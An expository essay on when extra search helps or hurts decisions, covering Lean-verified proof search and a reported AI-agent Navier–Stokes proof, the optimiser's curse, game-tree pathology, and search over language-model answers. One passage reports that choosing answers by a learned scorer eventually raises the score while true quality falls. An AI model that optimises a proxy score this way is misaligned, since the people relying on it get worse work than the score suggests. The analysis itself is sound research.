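Chess engines can rarely search to the end of the game, so they still depend on a score. In mathematics, the criterion can be exact. The program Lean accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the steps and definitions before it.

With such a checker, additional attempts can't make the answer worse. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and 30,000 have a 95% chance. The failed attempts only use up computing. Repetition helped much less in the Beer Game, where nothing filtered out a mistake that most of a model's answers shared. A search that relies on a faulty score can even make the choice worse.

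In September 2026, OpenAI used this kind of search on a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours and found that it can. A similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million.

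According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and an AI model then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

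In OpenAI's account, people also judged where more computation would be worthwhile. They began with all the open Millennium Prize problems (famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize) and a few easier ones. About 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach and moved agents to it from the other prize problems. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

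An unfinished proof counts for nothing by the checker's standard, so the returns to this search stayed at zero until the whole argument fitted together, whereas in chess they fall steadily. Someone who stopped as soon as an extra hour brought no visible improvement would have given up on the first day. The agents' partial results were still useful as guides, and OpenAI passed the best insights from each group on to the others.

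This is the clearest case of extensive deliberation helping with a problem that has many interdependent parts, but the agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had started the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours were traced to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been applying a little-used method to a related problem. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It is therefore hard to say how much of the success came from deliberation and how much from information.

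### What thinking can't supply

The farmer who can't see her reservoir can expect no more than 7.21 however long she deliberates, because even perfect reasoning only gets her to the best choice her information allows. A short walk to look at the reservoir raises that to 8.76. A more intelligent farmer would have the advantage of realising sooner that she should take the walk, but she would still have to take it. This limit is hard to see in chess and mathematics, because a chess player can see the whole board and a proof needs no measurements. Decisions in medicine, business and politics often depend on facts that are missing.

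Deliberation under a fixed criterion also can't give the decider a reason to change it. If the farmer judges every plan by profit, she can find more profitable plans by thinking more. But more thinking won't help her decide whether to accept a lower profit to keep the river from running dry, because she would judge that by profit too. To answer that question, she would have to care about something besides profit, which would mean that profit was not her only criterion to begin with.

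*Learning the Value of Value Learning* treats this kind of reflection as a separate activity, in which decision-makers refine how they describe and evaluate their options, and examines when it is worth the effort. A proof checker has the same limit as the farmer's profit figures. OpenAI's proof addresses an official version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but mathematicians have to decide whether that version is the one they most wanted solved.

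## When more search makes the choice worse

Few decision-makers have a check as reliable as Lean's. The farmer can judge her plans only by a score, and the more plans she compares, the more likely one of them is to look much better than it is.

### The optimiser's curse

Treat each score as the option's true value plus a random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s*. If *n* options have the same true value, the one with the highest score is just the one with the luckiest error. When the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the average of the luckiest error is

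*s* × ∫ *x* × *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*.

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one error is below *x* standard deviations. The other *n* − 1 errors must all be below the largest, so Φ(*x*) is raised to the power *n* − 1.

| Options compared | Average overrating of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* |
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
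| 100 | 2.51*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* |

If ten plans would each earn 50 and the farmer's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 65. This bias comes from picking the highest estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares it to the winner's curse in auctions. If several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

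The bias is smaller when options differ in true value, as they usually do. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values, replacing figures in the original paper that were much too low.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85*s* | 33% |
| 1*s* | 0.54*s* | 73% |
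| 2*s* | 0.21*s* | 92% |
| 3*s* | 0.07*s* | 98% |

### When the curse changes the choice

When the farmer compares more plans, the one she picks can disappoint her more and still earn her more. Suppose the true values of her plans have a standard deviation of 10, and so do her errors in estimating them. On average, half of any plan's apparent advantage is then real. The best-looking of ten plans seems to be 21.8 above average but is really 10.9 above. The best-looking of a hundred seems to be 35.5 above but is really 17.7 above.

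The general correction is to shrink each score towards the average. If the true values have mean *m* and standard deviation τ, the best estimate of an option's value is

*m* + τ² / (τ² + *s*²) × (score − *m*).

When every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks them all without changing their order, so the farmer would choose the same plan either way.

Shrinking the scores toward the average can change their order when some are noisier than others. Suppose plans earn 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The farmer scores a familiar plan at 8, with an error of about 1, and an exotic one at 10, with an error of about 6. After shrinking, the familiar plan's expected earnings are 7.6 and the exotic one's are 6.4. If she goes by the raw scores, she picks the exotic plan and earns 1.2 less on average than she would with the familiar one.

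In such cases, searching further can make the outcome much worse. Say she knows from experience that her current plan earns 10, and she starts reading about new plans that would each earn 6. Her estimates of the new plans are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3, and she switches whenever one looks better than 10.

| New plans considered | Chance that she switches | Average profit |
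|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 25% | 9.0 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.5 |
| 30 | 94% | 6.2 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 6.0 |

Good's theorem about free information doesn't rule this out, because she isn't using the information correctly. If she knew how unreliable her estimates were and how little new plans usually earn, she would stay with the tried plan.

An inflated estimate can also spoil an earlier decision. Suppose the farmer can rent a field for 8 and grow any of ten crops on it. Each crop would really earn 5, but her estimates have a standard deviation of 3, so the best-looking crop seems to earn about 9.6. Choosing that crop does no harm, since the ten are equally good, but she rents the field because of the estimate and loses 3. *The optimizer's curse* makes the same point about decision trees, where choosing the best-looking option at each later step is reasonable, but using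 its estimated payoff to value the whole tree overstates the tree's value.

### Looking further ahead in a game

Programs for games such as chess face this problem at every level of a search. In a minimax search, a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. If the replies to one move lead to scores of 3 and 8, and the replies to another lead to 5 and 6, the program values the moves at 3 and 5 and plays the second.

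In 1979, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, looking further ahead consistently gives worse moves, an effect called game-tree pathology. Until then, almost all researchers had believed that looking further ahead gave better moves.

A simple model of a game shows how more search can make a choice worse. Each player always has two moves. A position is won if the player whose turn it is can force a win, and lost otherwise. So at least one move from a won position leaves the opponent in a lost position, while both moves from a lost position leave the opponent in a won one. A program labels positions as won or lost and mislabels 10% of them, with independent errors.

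Let *u* be the chance that the program labels a won position as lost, and *v* the chance that it labels a lost position as won. If it instead looks one move further and works backwards, these become

- *v*′ = 1 − (1 − *u*)²
- *u*′ = *q* *v*² + (1 − *q*) *v* (1 − *u*)

where *q* is the share of won positions in which both moves win. A lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of the two positions that follow it. A won position with two winning moves looks lost only if it misjudges both, but if there is just one winning move, misjudging that one is usually enough.

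If all positions at the same level are independent and the balance between the players stays steady, *q* is about 0.24. If both errors start at 10%, looking one move further raises *v* to 19% and lowers *u* to 7%. Looking two moves further raises both to about 14%. Small errors grow by a factor of roughly 2(1 − *q*), or about 1.5, every two levels.

If neighbouring positions tend to be alike, so that *q* is 0.9, small errors shrink to about a fifth of their size over two levels. The table shows how often the program picks a winning move over a losing one, choosing at random when they look equal.

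| Further moves searched | Independent positions (*q* = 0.24) | Similar neighbours (*q* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 81% | 99% |
| 6 | 75% | 99.7% |

The program and its error rate are the same in both columns. Only the relation between neighbouring positions differs.

### Why chess escapes

Nau found the same contrast in two actual games. Judea Pearl invented the first to study how efficiently programs search. Players take turns cutting a board of 1s and 0s in half and discarding one half, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally. When a single square is left, the player who moved last wins if it is a 1. The squares are independent, and a program scores a position by counting its 1s.

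The second game has the same moves and scoring, but each step on the way to a square adds or subtracts a point, and the square is a 1 if the total is positive. Squares reached by similar routes therefore tend to match. These results from *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) show how often a program picks the winning move with 13 moves left.

| Moves searched | Independent squares | Related squares |
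|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 58.1% | 96.5% |
| 9 | 57.0% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

With independent squares, a program that searches 11 moves ahead chooses barely better than a coin toss. If it searches 12 moves ahead, it chooses perfectly, because it can then determine which moves win and no longer needs the score.

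*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) gives evidence against the suggestion that chess programs benefit from deeper search because their scores are more accurate near the end of the game. In Pearl's game, counting 1s picks the winning move 62% of the time with 13 moves left and 95% with three left, yet searching deeper still makes the choice worse. Chess programs' scores, by contrast, were notoriously inaccurate in the endgame. More accurate scores near the end can cure this pathology, but the accuracy has to improve very quickly. Nau cites Pearl's finding that in one class of games the error must fall by more than half with each extra move searched.

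More options per turn make pathology more likely. With seven moves left and two options per turn, searching five moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices in Pearl's game from 76% to 81%. With five options per turn, the deeper search lowered the share from 59% to 54%. In the game with related squares, the deeper search raised it from 97% to nearly 100%.

Nau also proved a general theorem about games in which a position's score depends only to a limited extent on its neighbours' scores and any position can have the top score. If such a game has enough moves per turn, a deeper search more often gives every move the same top value, so the program has to choose at random. The theorem applies only if the search stops before the game ends.

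In chess, a single move rarely changes much, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. Nau gives this as one reason why searching deeper doesn't make chess programs choose worse moves. Pearl's reason is that a chess game can end at almost any point. When a search finds a checkmate, that position's value is exact, however poor the program's other scores are.

Dependence between positions helps the searcher, which is consistent with interactions between variables trapping the farmer. In the fully linked NK model, as in Pearl's game, neighbouring options have unrelated values, whereas with only a few links per component they have similar values. A searcher with an imperfect score therefore does best where the variables are related loosely enough for one good option to lead to another.

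### Choosing among a language model's answers

A simple way to use more computing power with a language model is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score from a second model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 that generating more answers improves the choice only up to a point, after which the chosen answer's score keeps rising while its true quality falls.

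In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) studied beam search, in which a model keeps several partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and drops all but the highest-scoring ones. They tested three small models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They scored the partial solutions either by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, or with a separate model trained to judge whether each step is correct. The widest search kept four partial solutions and compared 16 candidates at each step.

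| Model | Perplexity: no search | Perplexity: widest search | Step scorer: no search | Step scorer: widest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The same search helped all three models with one scorer but none with the other. In one biology question, the search dropped the correct partial solution because its perplexity score was 0.009 lower than a wrong one's. In biology, the top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of selections.

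To explain this, Dalal and colleagues assume that one candidate is right and the rest are wrong. If the right one is better by Δ and the scorer's noise is σ, they calculate that search stops helping beyond about

1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates. That is fewer than three if Δ equals σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. At that point, the luckiest wrong candidate is expected to score as high as the right one.

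But this doesn't show that picking the highest score does harm. In their model, every score has the same amount of noise and the right candidate scores higher on average, so it is always more likely to come top than any particular wrong one. Picking by score therefore beats picking at random, however many candidates there are. Search lowers accuracy only if the scores systematically favour wrong answers, as perplexity might if wrong steps often read smoothly. The falls for Llama and Mistral are also less than one and a half times their standard errors, so they could be chance. The experiment is better evidence that a poor score makes search useless than that it makes it harmful.

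*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) examines why search can fail even with a scorer trained to judge steps. Some partial solutions are dead ends from which the model can't reach the right answer. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but also adds dead ends that might score well by chance. With a weak model, most candidates are dead ends.

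The risk compounds because the search can't recover once it has dropped every viable partial solution. If the chance of that is 5% at each step, the search still has a viable one after 20 steps only 36% of the time. Keeping more partial solutions lowers the risk at each step, because several dead ends must then outscore all the viable ones.

In one set of tests, ordinary search guided by scores for each step sometimes did worse than generating complete answers and picking the best. On 500 mathematics problems, with a limit of 16 solutions, the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 72.4% with step-by-step guidance and 75.2% by picking among complete answers.

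### Puzzles in which several answers must change together

A model can give a complete solution the wrong score, or the search can fail to find the solution with the best score. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) separates these two failures. In its method, a model is shown a completed puzzle and asked whether every answer is correct, and its probability of "Yes" is the score. A search program then changes the answers and keeps the highest-scoring version.

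One puzzle is to seat four guests according to a list of clues. The starting answer puts Ana and Dev in the same seat and scores 0.14. Moving Ben to seat 4 and Dev to seat 1 solves the puzzle and scores 0.80, but either move alone still leaves a conflict. The farmer has the same problem with seed and watering.

Stambler's joint search first measures how the score changes when it alters one answer, then when it alters two, which shows how the answers interact. The search uses these measurements to propose a new complete solution, which the model scores. In the seating puzzle, the search found the solution after checking 37 of the 256 possible arrangements.

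Without search, the model Qwen3.8-27B solved two of 128 logic puzzles. Changing one answer at a time raised this to eight, and doubling the rounds added nothing because the search had no new changes left to try. Joint search, followed by random changes to one or two answers, solved 30. It checked about 217 solutions per puzzle, compared with 43 for single changes, and took 1.8 seconds. More search clearly helped here because it could make changes that worked only in combination.

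However, the score limited how much search could help. Stambler had the model score every possible answer to 51 puzzles, each with at most 2,048 possible answers. The highest-scoring answer was correct for only 21 puzzles, so even a perfect search would have got the other 30 wrong. On a set of 68 short forms, checking every possible answer got 33 right, one fewer than a partial search did. That difference may be luck, but it shows how more search can replace a correct answer with a higher-scoring wrong one.

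Whether search helps also depends on how success is measured. On 47 of the puzzles, random changes to the answers of a model called StartLux Instant raised the number of fully solved puzzles from 10 to about 18, but lowered the share of correct individual answers from 76% to 65%. The score counted only fully correct solutions, so it did little to stop the search from discarding mostly correct ones. Joint search improved both measures, to 35 puzzles and 89%.

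### Errors that build up over long reasoning

Long reasoning can also fail when it doesn't involve scoring candidates and choosing among them. If each step relies on the one before, a single mistake can spoil everything after it. Someone who makes a mistake in 2% of steps has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps without one.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this in twelve language models. In the main task, a model had to rearrange a list into a given order by swapping neighbouring items, keeping exact track of the list after every swap. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems needing 10 swaps, 34% of those needing 30, and fewer than 10% of those needing more than 50.

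A constant error rate doesn't fit these results as well as one that rises along the chain. With an error rate of 2% at the start that grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, the chance of having made no mistake after *d* steps is about

exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²).

This falls to 50% after 22 steps. Across the twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% after 19 to 31 steps. For a 95% chance of success, the formula for GPT-4o allows only two or three steps.

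Guo and colleagues think that the models' attention to earlier steps becomes diluted as the text grows, though their evidence is a correlation. They also say that extended reasoning causes the failures, but their results don't establish this. Problems that need more swaps are harder to begin with, and encouraging models to reason for longer on the same problems raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. The results show that long reasoning becomes unreliable, but not that a shorter attempt at the same problem would have done better.

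Newer models had replaced the tested ones by the end of 2026, so the figure of 19 to 31 steps doesn't establish a limit for current systems. The pattern applies only to tasks that require an exact result at every step. In tasks that tolerate approximate answers, small errors may cancel out or not matter.

### What the remedies cost

Shrinking the scores takes almost no computing, but the decision-maker has to know how noisy each score is and how much the options really vary. In the earlier example, the familiar plan was better because plans varied by about 2. If they varied by 10, the exotic plan would still be ahead after shrinking, 8.9 to 8.0. A farmer who wrongly believes that plans vary little will ignore good new ones.

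Stopping a search early means missing some good options along with the overrated ones. When all scores were equally noisy, the farmer who stopped after ten plans instead of a hundred lost nearly 7 in true value. Dalal and colleagues suggest a trial run that compares a slightly wider search with no search on questions whose answers are known. The trial requires having such questions, and they must resemble the ones that come later.

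Another remedy is to change how the search uses the scores. Nau treated them as independent probabilities of winning and multiplied them, instead of taking the best or worst. This removed the pathology from Pearl's game. With 13 moves left, searching 11 moves ahead picked the winning move 68% of the time, up from 52%. But the new method won at most 55% of games against minimax, because winning takes a series of good moves. It also assumes the probabilities are independent, which is false for games like chess, although it did almost as well as minimax in the game with related squares.

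Joo and Klabjan make the search keep partial solutions that differ. A scorer that overrates one solution will probably overrate similar ones, so if the search keeps several of them, one scoring mistake can mislead the whole search. Their method was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons and added only 0.27% to the running time. They report average gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search, but these are relative gains, and most of them come from two contests of only 30 problems each. On the 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

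More accurate scores address the cause directly. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, halving the noise when neighbouring options are 1*s* apart raises the chance of picking the best from 73% to 92%. Halving the noise by averaging independent estimates takes four times as many estimates. Training a scorer can be more effective, but someone has to supply examples of good and bad judgments. With joint search, StartLux Instant, which its developers had trained to make such decisions, solved 35 of Stambler's 47 shared puzzles, while a general-purpose model of the same size solved eight.

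An outside tool works best against errors that build up over many steps. On the harder list problems, the models got 17% to 42% right by reasoning alone. When Guo and colleagues gave them a program that finds the exact answer, they got 76% to 94% right, and most of the remaining errors occurred when the models passed the problem to the program or copied its answer. Training one small model on correct solutions raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

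Such a tool works only if someone can write down the rules exactly and has enough computing power to apply them. That is possible for swapping items in a list, and for seating guests according to clues, where a short program could replace the model's score altogether. No program can calculate exactly what the farmer's new plan will earn. The closest she can get is to try it on a test plot, which takes up some land and a season.
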